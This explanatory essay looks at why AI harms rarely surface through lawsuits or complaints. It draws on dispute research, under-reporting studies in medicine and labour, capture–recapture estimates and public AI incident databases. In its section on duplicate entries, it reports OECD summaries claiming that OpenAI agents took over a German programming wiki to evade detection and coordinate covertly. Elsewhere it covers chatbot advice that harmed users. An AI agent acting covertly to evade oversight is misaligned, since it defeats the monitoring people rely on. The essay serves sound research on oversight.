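# Finding AI harms that no one complains or sues about

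## Why most AI harms never reach a court or a complaints desk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can injure people, cost them money or treat them unfairly. The most familiar way such harms come to light is that a victim sues or complains, and a court, a regulator or an ombudsman (an official who investigates grievances against public bodies or companies) examines the case. Lawsuits and complaints capture only a small part of the harm that people suffer, so methods that do not depend on the victim also matter. Public databases collect accounts of AI failures, some laws require companies to report serious events, developers monitor their own models, outside researchers test them, and certain public bodies can open an inquiry on their own initiative.

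One poisoning came to light through a medical case report rather than a lawsuit or complaint. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, once used as a sedative, which he bought online. Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He did not blame the chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery*, reports that he arrived convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told him, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.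 An OpenAI spokesperson responded to Live Science by pointing to terms that tell users not to rely on the output as their sole source of information.

The case became public because the doctors wrote it up for a medical journal. If they had treated the patient without learning about the chatbot, the hospital would have recorded a bromide poisoning and nothing about AI.

### Incidents, disputes and remits

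The poisoning was an *incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too.

A *formal dispute* is a lawsuit, or a complaint lodged with a body that must decide it. Some bodies are *complaint-driven*, meaning that by law or in practice they act only when someone brings them a case. An *own-motion inquiry*, also called own-initiative or own-volition, is one that a body opens without a complaint. With or without a complaint, a body can examine only the subjects, organisations and kinds of harm that the law allows, which together make up its *remit*. A data-protection authority can ask how a chatbot company handles personal data, but the chatbot's dangerous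 diet tip may well fall within another body's remit, or within none.

*Coverage* is the share of all harms of a given kind that a mechanism detects. If 100 people suffer a certain harm and a complaints office hears from five, its coverage is 5%. (Wei and Heim use the word instead for the range of people a reporting system invites to report.) Researchers have to estimate the total number of harms, because nobody has a list of the ones that went unnoticed.

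### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law studied this problem long before AI. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from injury to dispute into three steps. In *naming*, a person recognises that an experience harmed them. In *blaming*, they attribute the harm to someone else's fault and believe that something might be done about it. In *claiming*, they take the grievance to whoever seems responsible and ask for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects it in whole or in part. A delay counts as rejection if the claimant takes it for resistance.

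Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. The disease became a basis for compensation only when they came to see their condition as a problem, a step called naming. The next step, blaming, came when a worker held his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible.

Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most potential disputes are lost early, and suggested that naming, or recognizing that one has been harmed, may be the critical step. They explained that naming is hard to study because a researcher must, for instance, separate sick workers who do not know they are sick from workers who are well, and asking about symptoms may change what both groups believe. Records sometimes avoid this problem, as when loan documents identify house buyers with unfair contracts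 whether or not the buyers noticed. Logs of an AI system's decisions allow the same kind of check if someone with access reads them.

### The dispute pyramid

Miller and Sarat (1981) measured the later steps in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in each of five US federal judicial districts and asked about 33 types of problem over the previous three years, generally excluding those involving less than $1,000. About 40% of households reported at least one grievance. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 grievances, overall and for three kinds that departed from the general pattern. Torts here are injuries and property damage, including car accidents.

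| Stage | All grievances | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Disputes using a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

A small number of lawsuits does not always mean that the system failed people. Most tort claims met no resistance, which Miller and Sarat attributed to the routines of insurance companies. If an insurer pays a victim promptly, the victim has no reason to sue, so even a harm that has been put right may leave no court record.

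The figures for discrimination look much worse. Seven in ten people with such a grievance did not ask for a remedy, and 58% of those who did ask got nothing. Miller and Sarat offered some reasons: a person refused a job needs another job more urgently than a remedy, people who complain risk a reputation as troublemakers, and many are unsure whether what happened to them was illegal. These figures are probably the closest guide to what happens when software screens job applicants or tenants.

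Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans do seek redress when the stakes are substantial, and the 718 claims support that conclusion. But their count begins with grievances, which by their definition people have already perceived and blamed on someone. The survey could not separate those two steps, and Miller and Sarat warned against confusing the rate of grievances with the amount of injury. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary in the same journal issue, states that many unperceived injuries "have no hope of being recorded" in research of this type. Fifty in 1,000 therefore probably overestimates the share of injuries that reach a court, though some of the grievances would no doubt have failed on their merits.

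### Where AI harms drop out

AI makes it harder for people to recognize that they have been harmed, because they often do not know that a system was involved. An applicant ranked last by a hiring program gets the same rejection email as one passed over by a recruiter. If the program marks down older people, only a comparison of many applicants would reveal it, and no single applicant has the data.

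People may also like the output that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real chatbot conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to weaken a user's own grip on beliefs, values or actions. In every category, rated conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. A thumbs-up records a short-term reaction, and the study measured potential for harm, not actual harm, so the result does not show that these users were harmed. It does suggest that a feedback button is a poor way to detect this kind of problem. Training models on such ratings could even make the problem more common.

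To blame someone for a harm, a victim needs a culprit and a believable cause. The bromide patient blamed the wrong culprit. Sometimes even doctors can't establish the cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, reported a case of psychosis that arose alongside heavy chatbot use, but cautioned that it remains unclear whether chatbots cause such illness or worsen an illness already under way. A family that wants to blame the company has to overcome that uncertainty. In other cases the cause is clear, but the victim can't identify who is responsible. An AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps such as running code or using websites, may cause harm from a throwaway account that can't be traced to anyone. If the product is known, the victim still may not be able to tell whether the fault lies with the developer that built the model or the deployer that put it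 to use.

People rarely complain or sue when a harm is spread thinly across many of them. If a pricing system overcharges a million customers by two dollars each, the total is two million dollars, but no customer has a reason to spend an afternoon recovering two dollars.

Near misses rarely lead to a complaint or lawsuit because nobody was injured. A resident doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine described a patient who brought in a chatbot's dramatic recommendation, based on a mildly abnormal test result. The doctor could put the result in context. The same advice might have hurt a patient who acted on it alone, but this patient had nothing to claim for. US federal courts would usually dismiss such a claim. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had matched people by name alone to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let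 1,853 people sue for damages because the agency had sent their misleading reports to businesses. It refused the other 6,332, whose files contained the same kind of alert but had not been sent to any business.

### What removes the claims that do get made

Kritzer, a scholar of litigation, describes lawsuits as developing through stages separated by barriers, and these barriers continue after someone makes a claim.

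Many US consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often bars customers from joining a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked what rational lawyer would take the case for fees from a $30.22 claim. These clauses make small harms spread across many people harder to find, because they remove the class action, the usual way to make small claims worth bringing, and move any remaining disputes out of public view.

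Cost deters larger claims too. To show that a model caused an injury, a claimant may need expert witnesses and the developer's own logs, and the developer has an incentive to make both expensive. In England the loser generally pays much of the winner's costs as well as their own, so even a claimant with a decent case may decide not to sue.

A company can also pay a claimant to settle and stay silent. If the claimant has already filed suit, the allegation usually stays on the public record, but without any finding about whether it was true. If the parties settle before filing, the public learns nothing. The settlement may satisfy the claimant, but the next person the system harms has to build a case from the beginning.

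### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented, to show how the losses multiply. Suppose that an AI system harms 10,000 people. Of these, 30% notice that something is wrong, which leaves 3,000. Of those who notice, 40% blame the system (1,200), and 20% of those who blame it make a claim (240). One claim in ten becomes a formal dispute:

10,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 24

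Coverage is 0.24%. None of the four rates is implausibly low, and the last two can be compared with real data. The 1,200 people who blame the system correspond to Miller and Sarat's grievances, and 24 disputes from 1,200 grievances is 2%. Miller and Sarat found that 5% of all grievances reached court, but only 0.8% of discrimination grievances did. Those rates would give 60 cases and about ten cases here.

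If a reform made formal disputes so free and easy that every claim became one, the number of disputes would rise from 24 to 240, but the other 9,760 people would remain invisible. Felstiner and colleagues made a related point about legal aid and small-claims courts. Such reforms help people who have already turned their experience into a dispute, and if better-off people are more likely to get that far, the reforms may widen the gap they are meant to close.

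The cases that become formal disputes are also a skewed sample. Suppose two harms each have 10,000 victims, but 90% of victims notice the first harm and only 3% notice the second. If the other rates are the same for both, the first harm produces 72 formal disputes and the second produces two or three. Someone counting cases would think the first harm was about thirty times as common.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

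Political scientists call waiting for complaints *fire-alarm* oversight and going out to look for problems *police-patrol* oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) drew this contrast in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a paper on how the US Congress supervises government agencies, and Magazinnik summarizes it in the lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself reads documents, commissions scientific studies, conducts field observations and holds hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it lets citizens and interest groups do the monitoring by giving them access to information and standing to challenge agency decisions in court, and by making collective action easier.

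McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators will prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints, to "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, and that this preference is not a neglect of duty. Patrols take time and money, some of it spent examining agency conduct that no voter objects to. With fire alarms, the people affected do the monitoring, and their complaints direct legislators to what constituents care about. Legislators who want re-election can then step in and take the credit with little effort. On this view, a Congress that seems to be ignoring the agencies may be supervising them quite well.

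The argument for relying on complaints is good, and much of it applies to AI. Complaints take few resources to collect, and they come from people with a stake in the matter. A regulator that inspected chatbots at random would waste most of its time.

But the argument requires someone to notice the harm. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) later modeled the two kinds of oversight formally, treating a fire alarm as a signal from an informed party. That party has its own interests and might lie, so the model shows when legislators can still learn from it. Victims who have not noticed the harm, such as a rejected job applicant or a contented chatbot user, send no signal at all, so their silence looks the same as that of people who were not harmed.

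Interest groups are the best defence of the fire-alarm view. An organisation that gathers records of thousands of rejections can see a pattern that no single applicant can, much as a union doctor might spot a lung disease that each worker put down to age. But with AI systems, the developer or deployer usually holds those records, so the organisation has to find a way to get them.

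## Estimating how many harms go unreported

Coverage is the share of harms that get reported. Complaints offices and incident databases supply the number of reported harms, but researchers have to find the total elsewhere. They can survey a sample of people about what happened to them, search a sample of records for unreported harms, compare reports with a separately measured total, or use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many harms both missed. Most of the good estimates come from hospitals and workplaces, and there is much less evidence for AI.

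### Asking people

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They asked about four kinds of online harm that AI may have generated: scams, deepfakes (faked images or video clips), false information, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Of the respondents, 67% had encountered at least one of these a few times, and 39% had done so many times. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by scams and deepfakes at 58% each.

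These figures are closer to a measure of exposure than to a count of incidents, since people can encounter a scam without losing money to it. For each of the four harms, at least 20% of respondents were also unsure whether AI had produced what they saw.

The survey has a larger gap on AI that makes decisions about people. The researchers did not ask whether respondents had been through an AI loan or welfare assessment, because people would probably find it hard to say. Only 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits.

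Surveys work better when respondents report plain facts and the researcher decides whether those facts amount to a harm. Pay is a good subject for this, since workers usually know their hours and wages even if they don't know the law. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed US retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of the workers who had experienced violations, 26.5% complained, mostly to their own managers, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. The researchers attribute the low rate of complaints to fear of retaliation. Workers with a union were about eight times as likely to complain to the government.

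A survey of job applicants could use the first half of this design to record who applied, for which jobs, and with what result. It could not show whether a rejection was unfair, because a researcher needs the employer's records to determine that.

### Searching the records

The best-known example of a record search comes from hospitals. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding patients injured by medical care. It used 795 randomly chosen records of adults who had stayed more than 24 hours at one of three large US hospitals in October 2004. The first method was the hospitals' existing system for voluntary incident reports. The second was software that scanned the diagnostic codes hospitals assign when a patient leaves. In the third, trained reviewers read each patient's chart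 for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When reviewers found a trigger, they checked whether care had harmed the patient, and a physician then confirmed or rejected their finding.

| Severity of harm | Chart review | Scan of codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
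| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports captured four of 393 events, about 1%. None of the four involved a death or a patient who needed life-saving treatment, so even severe harms could go unreported. The hospitals had recognised safety programmes and outside funding for safety research, so reporting should have worked relatively well there.

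At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team also reviewed all the records the hospital held on the sampled patients, including financial and longer-term health records, as a standard for judging the three methods. Chart review had caught 94.9% of the patients with at least one adverse event, the scan of codes 5.8%, and voluntary reporting none.

Classen and colleagues say even their total is probably a minimum, because they could find only what someone had written down. The same limit would apply to AI, since a patient's chart would show chatbot use only if someone had recorded it.

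### Reports against a measured total

A single hospital study might be a fluke, but researchers have repeated the exercise many times for drugs. Many countries run schemes where doctors can report suspected side effects, and researchers can compare these reports with a study that looked hard for side effects in the same population. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such comparisons from 12 countries. In the median study, the reporting scheme missed 94% of the reactions that intensive data collection found. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

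The number of harms that each report represents varies widely between 82% and 98% under-reporting. If reports cover a share *c* of all harms, each report represents 1/*c* harms. At 82% under-reporting, *c* is 0.18, so each report represents between five and six reactions. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98%, 50. Multiplying a count of reports by a standard factor could easily give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

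Doctors report serious drug reactions more often than others, but most still go unreported. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. The rate was 85% in the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

Weil's *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (2010) cites a conservative estimate, from earlier work with Amanda Pyles, of about 130 overtime violations for each complaint to the US Department of Labor. This ratio overstates how many violations go undetected, because one complaint can reveal violations against many workers. San Francisco's labour standards office, for example, resolved 278 cases in one year and recovered money for 6,845 workers, about 25 per case.

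The variation between industries matters more than the average. Galvin, Round and Fine (2020), in *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement*, compared minimum-wage complaints to the San Francisco office from 2005 to 2018 with violations that they estimated from a federal household survey. A few of the industries show the pattern:

| Industry | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Violations per complaint |
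|---|---|---|---|
| Private households | 5,098 | 4 | 1,327 |
| Restaurants and bars | 2,392 | 80 | 30 |
| Social assistance | 1,524 | 2 | 811 |
| Food manufacturing | 1,471 | 5 | 293 |
| Repair and maintenance | 526 | 27 | 19 |

An inspector who followed complaints would visit repair shops well before private homes, where nannies and cleaners work, even though the estimated violation rate in private homes was almost ten times as high. Galvin and colleagues note that the industries with many violations and few complaints tend to employ many women and immigrants. They also warn that the true ratios are uncertain because some workers complain to state or federal agencies instead. But Weil and Pyles had already found the same weak link nationally, reporting in *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* that actual compliance explains a relatively small part of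 the variation in complaints.

Complaints can even fall while harm rises. In 2005, US immigration agents posing as workplace safety officials called construction workers at a North Carolina air base to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested the undocumented workers who came. Safety complaints from North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers then dropped sharply. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) tested whether this happened more widely, using Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared arrested people's fingerprints with immigration authorities. The programme started in different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013, so the researchers could compare counties before and after it began.

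They estimate that, at workplaces where every worker was Hispanic, the programme cut safety complaints by at least 18% and raised injury rates by at least 16%, relative to workplaces with no Hispanic workers. They think employers who expected fewer complaints spent less on safety. Neither effect appeared where a union represented the workers. Few workplaces match either extreme, so the effect on a typical workplace would be smaller. Still, a regulator watching only complaints would have concluded that these workplaces were getting safer.

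### Overlapping lists

When nobody has measured the total and there is no set of records to search, but two organisations have each compiled a partial list, researchers can estimate the total with *capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

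Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of incidents on each list, *m* the number that appear on both, and *N* the unknown total. If being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other, then the share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m*/*n*₂, should roughly equal the share of all incidents that the first list caught, *n*₁/*N*. Rearranging gives:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

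Suppose that one AI incident database holds 400 incidents, another holds 250, and 50 appear in both. The estimated total is then *N* = 400 × 250 / 50 = 2,000 incidents. Together the databases hold 400 + 250 − 50 = 600 different incidents, or 30% of that total, so an estimated 1,400 are missing from both. Even if every assumption holds, the estimate of 2,000 could be off by roughly 450 in either direction by chance.

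The most important assumption is that the two lists are independent, and AI incident lists are unlikely to be, because they draw heavily on the same news stories. A chatbot failure will probably be on both lists if the news covered it and on neither if it didn't. The more the lists rely on the same sources, the more they overlap, which lowers the estimated total and makes the lists look more complete. Suppose the true total is still 2,000, but shared news sources raise the overlap from 50 to 125. The formula now gives 400 × 250 / 125 = 800. The lists hold 525 incidents between them, so they appear to cover 66% of all incidents when they actually cover 26%.

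The estimate can also be too high. If two databases describe the same event so differently that nobody matches the entries, *m* is too small and *N* too large. Lists that specialise in different kinds of incident have the same effect. In the hospital study, the three methods' counts of 354, 35 and 4 add up to exactly the overall total of 393, as if no event had been found twice. That would make *m* zero, and the formula then has no answer. But zero overlap is hard to reconcile with the finding that chart review caught nearly every harmed patient at one hospital, so it may reflect how the researchers counted.

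With three or more lists, a statistician can test whether some pairs overlap more than chance would predict and adjust for it. No adjustment can account for harms that could never reach any list. If, besides the 2,000 incidents, a hiring program has unfairly rejected 8,000 applicants who will never find out, none of those rejections can appear on either list, so *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* stay the same and the formula still gives 2,000. At best, capture–recapture estimates the number of harms that somebody could have reported.

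### Prevalence figures beside lawsuits and appeals

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, posted on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that indicate potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number at over a million people a week. Ten days after the post, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

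Dividing the seven lawsuits by the 1.2 million people doesn't give the share of harms that lead to a lawsuit, because the 1.2 million figure isn't a count of harms. People who are already thinking of suicide bring those thoughts to a chatbot, and in some of these conversations the reply may have helped. The weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, since many of the same people probably return week after week. And because these conversations are so rare, the detector has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, that would be about 800,000 people, two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

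A comparison with lawsuits requires the share of these conversations in which the reply made matters worse. OpenAI reported that its update cut the number of replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted by 65–80%, but estimating how many people still receive such replies also requires the rate before the update. If that rate was 10% (an invented figure) and the cut applied equally to these conversations, between 2% and 3.5% would still fall short, or 24,000 to 42,000 people a week. A poor reply may do no damage, so this count would include near misses as well as harms. It would still be a far better denominator than 1.2 million, and OpenAI has the data to produce it.

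Refused health insurance claims are a cleaner comparison, because every refusal leaves a record and the patient has a formal way to contest it. On HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers refused in 2023, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. Insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that people appealed.

The 44% figure can't be applied to all refusals, because the people who appeal are likely to be those with the strongest cases. Some refusals are correct, and others concern a missing form that the hospital sends again. The figures also don't separate refusals made by software from those made by people, so they can't show how much of this is an AI harm. They do show that challenges can remain very rare even when people know that they have lost something and who refused them. People turned down by a hidden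 scoring system don't know either of these things.

### How far the figures carry over to AI

AI harms probably go unreported more often than the medical rates suggest. A doctor who reports a side effect knows which drug the patient took, has training in what to look for, and has a scheme to report to. Doctors still under-report, and a 2009 review strongly linked this to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) was written to update that review. Most people harmed by an AI system have no such professional to report the harm for them. Insurance records might otherwise supply a total, but they don't help much yet. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under general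 policies for cyberattacks or professional liability, where it is "largely unpriced and invisible".

However, AI harms may be easier to find than drug reactions in two ways. Journalists are much more interested in a story about a chatbot than in one about a familiar blood-pressure pill, so a striking AI failure may have a better chance of publicity than an ordinary drug reaction. Many AI systems also record every exchange, which makes a search like the chart review easier than it is in a hospital, at least for whoever holds the logs.

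The workplace figures fit some AI harms better than others. Fear of losing a job keeps workers quiet, and it would do the same to a warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm sets. The figures are a poor guide to how often people report bad advice from a free chatbot, since they have nothing to fear from complaining. Underpaid workers can check their payslips, but people may not know that an algorithm screened them. The share who report hidden screening may therefore be lower than the 1.4% of underpaid workers who went to an agency.

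For these reasons, multiplying a count of AI incidents by 17 or 130 would not give a reliable estimate of the true number. The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that the share of harms that gets reported differs enormously between kinds of harm, and is often lowest among the people with the least power to complain. A ranking of AI harms by number of reports is therefore even less trustworthy than the total number of reports.

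A fault can be discovered even when coverage is low, because one faulty model can harm many people in the same way. Suppose it harms 1,000 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. On average there would be five reports, but someone would still have to collect them and recognise that they describe the same fault.

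## Public databases of AI incidents

The editors or software behind public databases of AI incidents gather published accounts of AI failures, mostly news stories, and group the accounts that describe the same event. An incident can be included without a complaint from a victim, but only if someone has published an account of it. Three of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC.

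### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures, while AI companies had no shared record and kept repeating the same mistakes.

An entry begins when someone submits a document, usually a news article, with its web address, author, date and full text. An editor searches the database for the event. If it is already there, the editor attaches the document to the existing entry as another report. If the event is new, the editor has to decide whether it qualifies. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, list five questions for that decision:

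- Did a specific event happen, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
- Was an AI system involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the system help to cause the harm? Editors usually ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

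The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. Editors do not investigate whether the claims are true, so many titles contain words such as "allegedly".

One entry in the database can gather several reports of the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and the fumes injured workers. One news report led with the 54 people who needed treatment and another with the 24 who went to hospital, and both are filed under a single entry. Editors match reports to entries by hand, which becomes harder to keep up as submissions grow, so Russo and colleagues built software that suggests likely matches. Their copy of the database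 held 3,805 reports on 815 incidents.

The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,460 by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues also found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so what enters the database depends heavily on what these 123 people read.

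The rules also keep out some harms that contributors do notice. A study showing that a hiring program marks down older applicants would normally count as an "issue", not an incident, if it didn't identify any particular case. So the incident list tends to exclude statistical comparisons of many decisions, which are the evidence most likely to expose hidden discrimination. The rule for near misses is narrow too. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

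### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software where the AI Incident Database uses contributors and editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, in the version online in September 2025, describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. The OECD's software retrieves the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
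2. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Near misses fall among the hazards.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
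5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The document gives two figures for the daily yield of incidents and hazards, one of around 10 and one of 30. In mid-2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's list, which is about six times as many incidents as in the AI Incident Database.

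Part of that difference arises because the software adds new articles to an event for only four days. An article that appears later, such as a report of a lawsuit over an injury from the previous year, will probably become a separate entry.

### AIAAIC

Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on contributions from the public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 AIAAIC privacy and ethics cases, calls it the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and reports that it contained most of the incidents in the other two databases. That seems inconsistent with the thousands of entries in the OECD monitor, unless many of those are duplicates.

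On 23 September 2024 the researchers downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports of events from 2023 and 2024 and selected the 210 that carried a privacy or ethics label. They also read 20 random reports without those labels, and 12 fitted their definitions. If the same proportion held for all 412 unlabelled reports, about 247 relevant cases would lack the labels, more than the 210 selected. A sample of 20 is too small for a precise estimate, but it is enough to show that counting by label is unreliable.

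The study also found that AI developers and the organisations that use their systems rarely disclosed incidents themselves. The researchers therefore warn that their data omits or under-represents failures known only inside a company.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters:

- *Detection*: the harm is one that somebody could notice.
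- *Attribution*: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
- *Recording*: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- *Disclosure*: the record reaches someone who reports it.
- *Capture*: the database picks up the report.
- *Scope*: the report fits the database's definition.

The victim does not have to take any of these steps. The patient with bromide poisoning blamed his neighbour, but the poisoning still passed the first four steps because doctors learned about the chatbot and published the case.

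Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to be most likely to record sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related events, especially when the victims are English-speaking, well-resourced and vocal. Their examples are a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that end in litigation have a moderate chance of being recorded. The lowest chance goes to a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

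These percentages are invented to show how the filters' effects multiply. Each is the share of the remaining cases that passes a filter, starting from 10,000 cases of each harm.

| Filter | Self-driving car crashes: pass rate | Crashes left | Unfair credit scores: pass rate | Scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 9,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Recording | 100% | 9,000 | 50% | 250 |
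| Disclosure | 90% | 8,100 | 10% | 25 |
| Capture | 80% | 6,480 | 40% | 10 |
| Scope | 100% | 6,480 | 50% | 5 |

The database would include 65% of the crashes and 0.05% of the unfair credit scores. It would therefore show about 1,300 crashes for every unfair score, although the two harms were equally common.

The table also shows how little a database can do alone. If its staff doubled their capture rate for credit scores to 80%, the final number would rise from five to ten. If lenders had to tell every applicant that a computer had scored them, and attribution rose from 25% to 100%, the final number would rise from five to 20. Even if each case had a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, the database would miss almost half of them, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53.

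### One event, two entries

An event that passes every filter can still be recorded with the wrong date. Two OECD entries filed under 4 September 2026 describe OpenAI agents that took over DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and made more than 15,000 edits to it. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* gives May 2023 as the start, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* gives spring 2024. Both dates look too early, because OpenAI did not release Operator, its first agent that could use websites by itself, until January 2025.

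The OECD marks both summaries as AI-generated. Its software compares new events with existing ones and should have merged the entries. The four-day limit can't explain the failure, because the two share a filing date. The software compares summaries, so the conflicting years may have helped to keep the entries separate. In each entry, the explanation of why it counts as an incident cites harm to property, but the field for type of harm lists only reputational harm.

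One pair of entries doesn't show how common such errors are, but Mengesha and colleagues provide better evidence. They searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three individual cases. The eight entries for 2024 were reduced to one. Many of the removed entries were stories about the resulting lawsuits.

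Human editing reduces this problem but does not remove it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025: six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three general accounts. One of the general accounts covered OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Adding up the people mentioned in the 12 entries gives a total between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for the year before.

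### Harms to children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined all three databases to study harms to people under 18. Removing duplicates left 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers then classified each one by hand.

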